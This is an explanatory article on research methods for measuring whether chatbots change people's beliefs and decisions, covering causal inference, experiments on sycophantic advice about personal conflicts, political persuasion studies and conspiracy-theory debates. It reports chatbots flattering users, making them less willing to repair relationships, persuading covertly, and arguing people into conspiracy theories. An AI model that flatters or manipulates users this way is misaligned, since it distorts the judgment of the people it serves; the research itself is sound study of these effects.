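# How researchers measure whether AI chatbots change what people believe and decide

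## What it means to say a chatbot changed someone's mind

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People use chatbots to look things up, draft emails, and work out what to think about a vaccine, a candidate or a quarrel with a relative. Researchers in political science, psychology, economics and computer science are trying to measure whether, and how much, these conversations change what people believe and decide.

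Many people have such conversations. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% said they use chatbots. Of all those surveyed, 42% said they use them to search for information and 10% for emotional support or advice. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. The number of distinct people may be lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI's 2025 study counted users by account and browser cookie, so one person can be counted several times.

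About half of American adults use chatbots, but comparing them with the half who don't is not an easy way to find out how chatbots affect people. Explaining why requires a definition.

### One person, two outcomes

Suppose a woman argues with her brother about who should look after their mother, then describes the argument to a chatbot. Afterwards, she rates how sure she is that she was in the right as 80 out of 100. Whether the chatbot changed her mind depends on the rating she would have given that same evening without the conversation. If she would have said 65, the chatbot raised her rating by 15 points. If she would have said 80 anyway, it had no effect on her rating, however persuasive the transcript looks.

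Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the chatbot and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it. They call the two numbers potential outcomes, and the causal effect is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that people would blame a dish for someone's death if that person would have lived without eating it. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation in 1923, and Donald Rubin, another statistician, made it standard from 1974 on. Rubin defined the effect of one treatment relative to another, so the definition includes a control condition, which is whatever the treatment is compared with.

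Researchers can't observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. The woman talked to the chatbot, so they can record her rating after the conversation, Y(1), but not the rating she would have given without it, Y(0). *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A rating from before the conversation helps, but it isn't Y(0), because she might have cooled off by evening without the chatbot, or her brother might have phoned to apologize.

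So researchers mostly estimate an average effect over many people instead of the effect on each individual. This is written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for "the average of". Opposite effects can cancel out in this average. If a chatbot makes half its users 15 points surer of themselves and the other half 15 points less sure, the average effect is zero.

### Why users and non-users make a bad comparison

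Write D = 1 for people who use chatbots and D = 0 for people who don't. A survey can show what users believe with the chatbot and what non-users believe without it. The gap between those two averages splits into two parts:

E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]
= (E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The vertical bar means "among people with". The first bracket is the average effect of the chatbot on its users. The second is selection bias, the difference in belief that would exist between the two groups even if none of them had ever used a chatbot. A survey measures only the sum of the two brackets.

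Selection bias can produce the whole gap in beliefs between chatbot users and non-users. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, chatbots have no effect on anybody, but lonely people are more likely both to use chatbots and to believe that most people can't be trusted.

| | Chatbot users | Non-users | Share holding the belief, with or without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely (400 people) | 300 | 100 | 60% |
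| Not lonely (600 people) | 200 | 400 | 20% |

Among the 500 users, 180 lonely people and 40 others hold the belief, or 44%. Among the 500 non-users, 60 lonely people and 80 others hold it, or 28%. A survey of this town would show a gap of 16 percentage points, all of it due to selection bias, but a newspaper might well report that chatbots make people distrustful.

Loneliness is a confounder here because it influences both chatbot use and the belief, which makes the two correlated. A researcher who had measured loneliness could compare lonely users with lonely non-users, find that 60% of each group held the belief, and correctly conclude that the chatbot had no effect on it. This comparison works in the invented town because loneliness is the only confounder and the researcher knows about it. Real data may contain other confounders that no one thought to ask about.

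The bias can also reverse the sign of a real effect. Suppose the chatbot in this town lowers distrust among its users by 10 points. Distrust would then be 34% among users and still 28% among non-users, so the survey would make a helpful product look harmful. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* gives a similar example, in which aliens see that COVID patients on ventilators die more often than other patients, remove the ventilators to save them, and cause more deaths. Doctors had put the sickest people on ventilators, much as people may turn to a chatbot for comfort because they already feel bad.

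An effect can also fail to show up in the data. The same chapter describes a sailor who turns her rudder to cancel each gust of wind. The boat goes straight, so the rudder seems to an onlooker to do nothing. Similarly, if people consult a chatbot about vaccines only when they have doubts, and the chatbot settles those doubts, they may end up exactly as confident as people who never had any. There would then be no difference between users and non-users, even though the chatbot had a large effect.

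ChatGPT users tend to be younger than non-users. Pew Research Center found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and older. Any opinion that varies with age will also vary with ChatGPT use, even if ChatGPT has no effect on it.

A similar selection problem affects comparisons of searches with and without AI summaries. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, cite an analysis of Google use in which people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits that showed an AI summary and 15% of visits that did not. They warn that this is an association, not an estimate of the summaries' effect. In their own data, from thousands of identical searches run around the world, Google gave AI answers in 2025 to 60% of queries phrased as questions but only 12% of navigational queries. This may explain part of the gap, because people type navigational queries to reach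 a particular site and would click a result with or without a summary.

Even a study that removed all selection bias from such data would estimate only the first bracket, the effect on people who chose to use a chatbot. People who chose not to use one might react quite differently, and a school system considering giving every pupil a chatbot needs to know about both groups.

### What random assignment fixes

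Researchers can solve this problem by choosing at random who talks to the chatbot, instead of letting participants decide. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each person, and only those who get heads talk to the chatbot. The result doesn't depend on loneliness, age, or anything else about the person, so the two groups would on average have had the same beliefs without the chatbot. The second bracket is then zero on average, and the raw gap is an estimate of the effect.

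In the invented town, splitting the 1,000 people at random puts about 200 lonely people in each group of 500. About 36% of each group then holds the belief, and the 16-point gap disappears. Random assignment also tends to balance confounders that nobody has measured or thought of, which is the main reason researchers trust randomized experiments more than surveys with statistical adjustments.

The two groups match only on average. In any single draw, chance will put a few more distrustful people in one of them. With 500 people per group, the typical accidental gap in this town is about 3 percentage points, so a study of that size could easily miss a true effect of 2 points. With 5,000 per group, the typical gap is about 1 point.

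Randomization also doesn't solve some problems. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) sets out the conditions a chatbot experiment has to meet. One is that each person's outcome depends only on their own assignment, which fails if participants tell each other what the chatbot said. Another is that everyone assigned to a condition gets the same well-defined treatment. If participants ignore their assignment, the comparison gives the effect of being assigned a chatbot (the intent-to-treat effect), which can differ from the effect of using one.

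### Which effect?

Each study of chatbots aims to measure a specific quantity, which statisticians call the estimand: the effect of what, compared with what, on which outcome, for whom. Two careful studies with different estimands can report very different numbers and both be right. Even a study with perfect random assignment and thousands of participants doesn't measure "the effect of chatbots", because there is no single such effect.

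The comparison matters most, I'd say, if one had to pick, but a plain example makes the point better than a ranking.

In the example of the woman and her brother, she is at 80 after talking to the chatbot and would have been at 65 if left alone with her thoughts. If a talk with a sympathetic friend would have brought her to 78, and a chatbot that pressed her on her brother's side of the story would have brought her to 60, then the effect of the same conversation is 15 points compared with no help, 2 points compared with the friend and 20 points compared with the more critical chatbot. The first comparison is relevant to whether talking to the chatbot does anything, the second to whether it is worse than what people did before, and the third to how a company should build it.

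A search engine is another natural comparison, since many people use chatbots to look things up. Aral and colleagues compared search tools built on language models with traditional search in two randomized experiments. The language model tools halved the time people spent on a task. Accuracy was similar when the model was right, but people relied on it too much when it was wrong. The tools would presumably have looked better if they had been compared with no help at all.

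Studies also differ in what they change. Some give people a chatbot or take it away, and so measure the combined effect of everything that follows from access, including new habits, dozens of conversations and perhaps fewer calls to friends. Others leave access alone and change how the model behaves, for instance by making it less sycophantic, so that it agrees with or flatters the user less often than before when the facts don't warrant it. Still others change a single conversation. A large effect from one conversation doesn't imply a large effect from access, because most people may never have that conversation on their own.

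Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. The woman's stated belief, her confidence in it, how she treats her brother the next day and what she decides about their mother's care are four different things, and a chatbot could change one without changing the others. If she already thinks she is right and becomes more confident, a study that counts only people who switch sides will record no change. This is a practical concern because Aral and colleagues describe experiments in which people using a language model sought out a narrower set of views than people using ordinary search, and in which an opinionated tone tended to reinforce what users already thought.

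The effect can also fade over time. If the woman is 15 points surer right after the conversation and 6 points surer a month later, the persistence of the effect is 40%. Researchers who stop measuring after five minutes can't tell whether the effect will fade partly, as it did here, last in full, or be gone by the next morning.

### The conversation depends on the person

Unlike a pill with a fixed dose, a conversation with a chatbot varies from person to person, because each participant writes part of it. Fresh and Shin illustrate the problem with an imagined experiment on whether uncivil political talk changes people's attitudes to democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns participants to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist calms things down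 and has a fairly polite exchange, while the troll replies with an insult and the conversation escalates.

Randomly assigning people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot lets researchers measure the effect of getting the uncivil one, but not the effect of incivility itself. Scoring the transcripts and comparing people who had heated conversations with people who had calm ones would bring back selection bias, even within a randomized experiment, because the people in heated conversations are often the ones who made them heated.

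Even without that problem, instructing a chatbot to be civil can change several things at once. It may also make the chatbot seem more expert or lead to longer conversations, and any of these changes could be what influences people. The same words can also mean different things in different contexts. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that tells a user it understands their concern about democratic institutions, which comes across as sincere after a respectful exchange but sarcastic after a string of dismissive replies.

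The table describes several of the effects that Fresh and Shin distinguish and what a researcher would have to randomize to measure each one.

| Effect of | Question | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's instructions and settings | What happens if people get this system and not that one? | Randomly assign the system |
| The opening message | Does the first line matter? | Randomly assign the first line |
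| A later message | Would another reply at this point have changed the outcome? | Randomize the reply at that point in the conversation |
| A feature, such as civility | Does civility itself matter? | Vary civility separately from everything that tends to come with it |
| The whole conversation | What if this person had had that conversation? | Random assignment of the system is not enough, because the person helps to write the conversation |

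The design a study needs depends on its claim. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to know the overall effect of each, because it will release the whole version. A study can measure that effect if its participants resemble the company's users. The same instructions would have a different average effect in a population with more trolls. Showing that flattery, civility or good evidence persuaded people takes a stronger design. Fresh and Shin suggest randomizing the chatbot's next message at chosen points, which gives a cleaner comparison but only for those points. They also warn that a system that changes between participants, through updates or a memory of earlier conversations, is no longer one fixed treatment.

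### The main methods

In vignette studies, researchers show people a written situation along with a chatbot's response and ask how they would judge it or what they would do. Experiments with assigned conversations randomly place people in a live exchange with a chatbot or in a control condition, and usually measure them soon afterwards. Longer trials have participants use an assigned chatbot for weeks. In access trials, researchers offer a random share of people a chatbot and let them decide how much to use it. Experiments on live platforms change what a random share of real users see during ordinary use. Log analysis uses records of conversations people had for their own reasons, usually with no control group. Natural experiments use bans, outages and sudden model changes, which alter people's access for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

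## Vignettes and live conversations about personal conflicts

Participants in a vignette experiment imagine being one of the people in a written situation, such as a family quarrel, and read a randomly assigned chatbot reply. Everyone in the same condition reads the same words, so participants' own behavior can't shape what the chatbot says, as it would in a live conversation. The drawback is that participants don't actually converse with the chatbot.

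In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used both vignettes and live chats to study how sycophantic advice affects people in a conflict. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. An earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers two of the three experiments and includes the vignettes, the survey questions and the chatbots' instructions.

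### A vignette experiment, step by step

The stories came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users decide who was at fault. The team picked four posts in which Reddit users blamed the writer but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did not. In one, a man spending Christmas at his brother's house tells his parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of Christmas. In another, a 15-year-old girl tells her mother, in front of the mother's family, that her aunt is the one who raised her.

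The sycophantic reply was GPT-4o's own defense of the writer. For the non-sycophantic reply, the team had GPT-4o rewrite that defense in the same style so that it blamed the writer, using the arguments from the Reddit comment. The two replies therefore open with opposite verdicts on whether the man is in the wrong. The team also made a warmer, chattier version of each, for a total of four replies per story.

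Each participant read one story and one reply, both picked at random, and wrote a few sentences about the reply. They then wrote a message to the other person in the story, such as the sister-in-law, "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong". Next, they rated how right their behavior had been, from 1 to 7, and answered three questions about repairing the relationship: whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of those three answers is the repair score. The survey took about 12 minutes and paid $2.50. Of 832 recruits, 28 failed an attention check, which left 804.

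To estimate the effects, Cheng and colleagues fitted this equation to the ratings:

rating = a + b·S + c·W + d·(S × W) + error

S is 1 if the reply was sycophantic and 0 if not, and W is 1 if it was warm and 0 if not. So b is the effect of sycophancy when the reply is in a plain style, and b + d is its effect when the reply is warm. For rightness, the estimate of b was 2.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 1.75 to 2.39. The estimate of d was only −0.07, so warmth barely changed the effect of sycophancy. Averaged over both styles, people who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 2.04 points (62%) more in the right than those who read the non-sycophantic reply, and their repair scores were 1.45 points (28%) lower.

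The published version adds a second vignette experiment, with 801 people. Cheng and colleagues reused the plain replies but told half the participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the writer more and rated the advice as better, but the label had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

### From an imagined quarrel to a real one

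In the live experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own past. The researchers first showed them four example conflicts, including leaving a sibling out of a small party and going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, and asked whether they had experienced something "very similar". They recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who had not. Another 32 failed an attention check, leaving 800 participants.

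Each participant then described the conflict to one of two chatbots and talked about it for eight rounds. Both chatbots were GPT-4o with added instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both had instructions to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest apologizing or any other step unless the user asked about it. Afterwards participants answered the same rating questions as in the vignette study.

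| | First vignette study (804 people) | Second vignette study (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of sycophancy on self-rated rightness | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Effect on willingness to repair | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The preprint's text mistakenly omits the minus sign from the live repair estimate, giving 0.49 instead of −0.49. The preprint's regression table and the published article both have −0.49, and the interval beside the figure in the text runs from −0.75 to −0.22.

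The 62% increase refers to the average rating, which rose from about 3.3 to about 5.3, not to the number of people who thought they were right. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the team had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the increase would have been about 89%.

Expressing the effects in standard deviations avoids this problem. Calculated from the confidence intervals, the live effects are roughly 0.6 SD for rightness and 0.25 SD for repair. If the repair scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who talked to the sycophantic chatbot was less willing to make amends than about 60% of those who talked to the other one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. So one short conversation changed people's view of the quarrel quite a lot, but had a smaller effect on what they intended to do about it.

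### Why the live effects are smaller

Participants in the live study had information that the chatbot lacked. They had been part of the conflict and knew the other person, and most had probably decided long before who was to blame. Someone reading about a stranger's Christmas has only the story and the chatbot's reply to go on. Live participants could also argue with the chatbot or change the subject.

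The average ratings fit this explanation. After a sycophantic reply, people rated their own rightness at about 5.3 in the first vignette study, 5.1 in the second and 5.1 in the live study. After a non-sycophantic reply, the averages were about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.1. So the effect on rightness is smaller in the live study mostly because people whom the chatbot blamed for their own real conflict still rated their rightness fairly highly. The pattern is less clear for repair scores, because both groups were closer to the middle in the live study.

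But nobody randomly assigned people to a vignette or a live chat, so the difference between the two effects is not an experimental result. The studies differed in several ways. The live study included only people who could recall a suitable conflict, about half of those recruited. The vignettes described behavior that Reddit had condemned, while the team chose the live examples because either side could have a reasonable case. The vignette replies began with a verdict, while the live chatbots worked theirs into a conversation. Some live participants may also have apologized long ago, which would change the meaning of a question about whether they should apologize.

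Another reason for caution is that the effect on rightness was half a point smaller in the second vignette study than in the first, even though the second used replies from the first and nearly the same procedure. The second vignette study and the live study differed by about as much. To isolate the effect of live conversation, a researcher would have to recruit one group of people, collect a real conflict from each, and randomly assign them to chat about their own conflict or read about someone else's.

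### Compared with which chatbot?

Both groups in each experiment got a chatbot's opinion, or what they took for a person's. Write Y(s) for a person's rating after the sycophantic chatbot, Y(n) after the non-sycophantic one, and Y(0) with no chatbot at all. The experiments estimate the average of Y(s) − Y(n), which has two parts:

Y(s) − Y(n) = [Y(s) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − Y(n)]

The first bracket is the effect of approval, and the second is the effect of disapproval with its sign reversed. In the live study they add up to 1.04 points, but the data don't show how much each contributes. If participants would have rated themselves 5.1 without any chat, the sycophantic chatbot had no effect on average and the other one lowered their ratings. If they would have rated themselves 4.1, the sycophantic chatbot raised their ratings and the other one had no effect on average. A rating taken before the chat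 would have helped, but participants rated themselves only afterwards.

Ben Tappin makes this objection in an essay, *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* He accepts that the experiment is well designed to compare more and less sycophantic AI. But he points out that without a chatbot, most people would turn to a spouse or friend, or brood alone, rather than consult an AI instructed to condemn them. A friend may well take their side more readily than the non-sycophantic chatbot did, and perhaps more than the sycophantic one. The finding that AI models endorse users' actions 49% more often than humans do doesn't settle this, because the humans in that comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit, with some advice columnists.

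Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as mild approval. For example, if someone says they left their sister out of a party and asks what to do next, a chatbot that simply answers the question has arguably accepted that leaving her out was fine.

Other studies make finer comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with one that offers several perspectives and doesn't take sides. Two of its studies add a third chatbot that challenges the user. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) uses five degrees of validation instead of two kinds of reply, so researchers can see whether a little agreement has as much effect as a lot. Even with these comparisons, researchers still need a group that doesn't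 discuss the conflict with a chatbot.

The kind of validation a chatbot gives also matters. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih in which more than 1,200 people talked to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot expressed empathy reported less anger than those whose chatbot ignored their feelings. Cheng and colleagues told both of their live chatbots to be empathic, so their result concerns endorsing what someone did and is not evidence that chatbots should be cold.

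### How close is the sycophantic chatbot to a real one?

The effects of a chatbot with special instructions are weak evidence about ordinary use unless ordinary chatbots behave similarly. To check this, Cheng and colleagues gave conversations from the live study to GPT-4o and GPT-5, without the special instructions, and asked for the next reply. Both models endorsed users' actions at rates close to those of the sycophantic chatbot and far from those of the non-sycophantic one. The check is imperfect because, after the first exchange, the models were continuing a conversation in which another chatbot had already taken a side.

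The experiment therefore estimates the difference between something like a mainstream chatbot of 2025 and a chatbot that always finds the user at fault, which no company is likely to sell. A company that wanted to reduce sycophancy would choose something in between, and the effect of that smaller change could be much less than 1.04 points.

A more direct approach is to include a group that uses an unmodified chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) does this in an experiment with 557 people trying to discover a hidden rule. Other groups got feedback that tended either to confirm or to disconfirm their guesses.

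### Sycophancy and political attitudes

Steve Rathje and colleagues used a design that comes closer to separating approval from disapproval, though they studied political opinions rather than personal conflicts. In their first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, another with a chatbot that questioned them, and a third with an unmodified chatbot. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their position on gun control and their certainty about it before and after the chat.

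On gun control, at least, the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more certain, while the questioning chatbot did the opposite. This doesn't show how much of the 1.04 points in the conflict study came from each chatbot, but it makes it less likely that all of them came from the disapproving one. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

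Their third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which feature of the chatbots changed attitudes. Some of the affirming chatbots gave facts that supported the user's side, and others only validated the user. The team divided the disagreeing chatbots in the same way. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. Fresh and Shin call for this kind of design when a researcher wants to attribute an effect to one feature of a chatbot rather than to the whole system. The results suggest that removing flattery but keeping the selective evidence might make a chatbot less pleasant to use without making it much less polarizing.

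Flattery and selective content are harder to separate in the conflict study. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the non-sycophantic one did so much more often. They suggest that this narrower focus may be why people became less willing to make amends. But the same instructions changed both the chatbot's verdict and its attention to the other person, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

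### Did participants guess the purpose?

Participants in an experiment sometimes guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a particular worry here because a chatbot tells people for eight rounds that they were in the wrong, and soon afterwards they rate how wrong they were. Some may change their rating because they think they are supposed to, then return to their old opinion once the session ends.

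People notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy, and the ratings differed by 2.32 SD, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. But people can notice that a chatbot is agreeable without guessing a study's hypothesis. Each of Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of reply and had nothing to compare it with. In their written comments on the live chat, 7% of people with the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of people with the other one described it as objective or unbiased. The similar percentages are a little reassuring, but most people didn't mention objectivity or bias at all.

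Suspicion may also differ between the groups. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants who think a chatbot is biased may discount what it tells them or suspect that the study is about its bias. Random assignment can't keep this difference in suspicion from distorting the results, because the treatment itself causes it.

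Cheng and colleagues found that the effects held when they varied the tone of the reply or who supposedly wrote it, and when they adjusted for the type of conflict and for participants' age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI. These checks rule out some other explanations, such as an accidental difference between the groups, but they don't address guessing, because the verdict was equally plain in every version.

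The messages to the other person are better evidence because people had to state their position in their own words. In these messages, 75% of participants who got a non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got a sycophantic one. But participants who had guessed the study's purpose could write an apology as easily as they could tick a box, and the request to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong" encouraged people to repeat the verdict they had just read.

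To test for guessing more directly, researchers could tell a random half of participants that the research team expects the opposite result, and see whether the effect shrinks. Or they could ask about the conflict again a week later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the first.

### Whom the result covers

All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, recruited online. Cheng and colleagues found few traits that made the effects stronger or weaker, and conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. The data support this conclusion less strongly than they support the average effect, because the difference in effect between two halves of a sample, such as men and women, has twice the margin of error of the overall effect. If the effect on rightness in the live study were 0.45 points larger in one half than in the other, the team would have had only about an even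 chance of detecting the difference, and a lower chance after correcting for the many traits they tested. In the first vignette study, people who felt more positive about AI were swayed more on rightness, but the live study did not reproduce this.

### Intentions, apologies and the other person

The repair score records what people said they should do when asked minutes after the chat. None of these experiments required anyone to apologize, and the messages in the vignette studies were addressed to people who weren't there. It is unknown whether a half-point difference would lead to fewer real apologies, because many people who decide to apologize never do, and others apologize later regardless of what a chatbot told them.

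Tracking what participants did after the live study would be difficult, partly because the team told everyone at the end that the chatbot's opinion had been randomly assigned and was not a real judgment of them. This debriefing protects people from acting on an arbitrary verdict, but anything they did next would reflect the debriefing as well as the chat.

The researchers never heard from the other person in the conflict, so they couldn't check who was right. The vignettes at least have an outside standard, since Reddit users had blamed the writer. If we accept that verdict, a reply that makes participants less willing to apologize has made their judgment worse. The live study has no such standard, and it deliberately used conflicts in which either side might have a point. Some participants presumably had done nothing wrong, and the non-sycophantic chatbot may have been the one that distorted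 their judgment, by pushing them towards an apology they didn't owe. To find out how often each chatbot distorted people's judgment, researchers would need to collect accounts from both people in a conflict, have independent judges read them, and then ask the other person whether they received an apology.

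## Assigned conversations that try to change political and factual beliefs

Researchers who study political and factual beliefs can choose the topic in advance and often check which claims are true. Neither is easy with personal conflicts. Most also measure beliefs both before and after the conversation, which Cheng and colleagues did not do.

### The standard design

Each participant first rates how much they agree with a statement, for instance that the government should freeze rents, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a chatbot with instructions to argue for the statement, or to a control condition, which is often a chat about something harmless like cats and dogs. Finally they rate the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups, usually by fitting an equation like this one:

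final rating = a + b·T + c·(first rating) + error

T is 1 for people who got the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the control group, so b is the chatbot's effect. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average. Including the first rating reduces noise, because most of the variation in final ratings comes from opinions people held before the study. If first and final ratings have a correlation of r, including the first rating multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − r². With r = 0.8, researchers need about 36% as many people for the same precision.

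Asking people for their opinion twice can distort the results, because those who have just put a number on their opinion may stick to it to seem consistent, or may guess what the study is about. In most of these experiments the chatbot also argues openly, whereas in one eight-week stealth trial the chatbots slipped arguments into everyday conversations.

### The largest set of experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 19 language models and 707 political positions. The participants were UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Conversations could last from 2 to 10 turns and averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues report 42,357 separate Prolific accounts. The usual figure of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts some people more than once.

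Across all conditions, the chatbots moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the position they argued for. These are points on the agreement scale, not the share of people who changed sides, although the team calls them percentage points. The average could mean that everyone moved 9.4 points, or that one person in five moved 47 points and the rest didn't move.

The team also randomly varied the model, its instructions and whether it had information about the participant, which let them estimate how much each mattered.

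| Change | Difference in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |

The figure for computing power is less reliable than the others because it comes from a trend across models, and models that differ in size often differ in other ways.

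Chatbots that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. But the team randomized instructions rather than the number of claims, so the extra claims may not explain the whole difference. An instruction to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or the length of its messages. It did lower accuracy in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, where 62% of claims were accurate under the evidence instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims don't seem to have increased persuasion, because when the team told a Llama model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

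### A message, a list of facts or a debating champion

All of these effects would look smaller if the control group had read something persuasive. Some participants in the levers study read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which moved them 6.1 points compared with the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than the message did. The paper calls this a 41% advantage, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.60 points more. For both models, a message that takes a minute to read had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third may not all be due to interaction, because a nine-minute conversation contains far more argument than a 200-word message. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers could have some people read the transcript of someone else's conversation.

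A static text can also have very little effect, depending on what it contains. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another just after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants in the main analysis believed a conspiracy theory about the event. Some debated it with a chatbot, some read a list of 15 sourced facts, and some chatted about cats and dogs. In the Kirk experiment, the debate lowered belief by 7.5 points compared with the pet chat and 6.5 points compared with the list, so the list lowered belief by only about 1 point compared with the pet chat. Everyone who read the list got the same facts, whatever their theory, while the chatbot could respond to what each person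 had written.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a non-political chat, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

AI could also write much faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The team then used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach them, and limited another AI to human speed and message length. The limited AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). So AI's lead probably came from how much it could write in the time, rather than from a better sense of what each person would find convincing.

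### Chatbots and search engines

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. The other two served as that person's control. Before and after the research, everyone rated true and false statements about all four topics on a scale from 1 to 7.

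The score for each topic is the rise in belief in true statements minus the rise in belief in false ones. The effect of research is the score for researched topics minus the score for unresearched topics, which removes any change due simply to rating the statements twice. Research improved people's beliefs by 0.26 points on this measure, and the difference between chatbot and search users was only 0.02 points.

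The chatbots helped compared with doing no research, and their estimated difference from search was only 0.02 points. The interval around that estimate runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the data are compatible with chatbots being better than search by half of the 0.26-point benefit, or worse by a third of it. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they present the result as support for no difference because the interval contains that whole range. Showing equivalence would require the interval to fit inside the range.

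In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no detectable difference from the ordinary version. However, the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The result is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that always takes the same side, and its apparent conflict with the levers study may not be real.

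*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting false photo captions. Participants in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with false captions, then got source links, a written explanation, a chatbot that led them through checking the claim, or no correction. Compared with no correction, the chatbot improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.097 SD. The written explanation improved it by 0.042 SD and the links by 0.019 SD, but neither of these two effects was statistically significant.

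The chatbot's effect was 0.055 SD larger than the written explanation's, a gap that chance could easily produce with roughly 1,100 people per group. All three corrections reduced willingness to share the false claims by nearly the same amount, 0.11 to 0.12 SD. For a website deciding whether to pay for a chatbot, there is no sign that it would reduce sharing more than a written explanation would.

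### Arguing for true and false claims

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Chatbots might also be able to increase such belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

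| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | When told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
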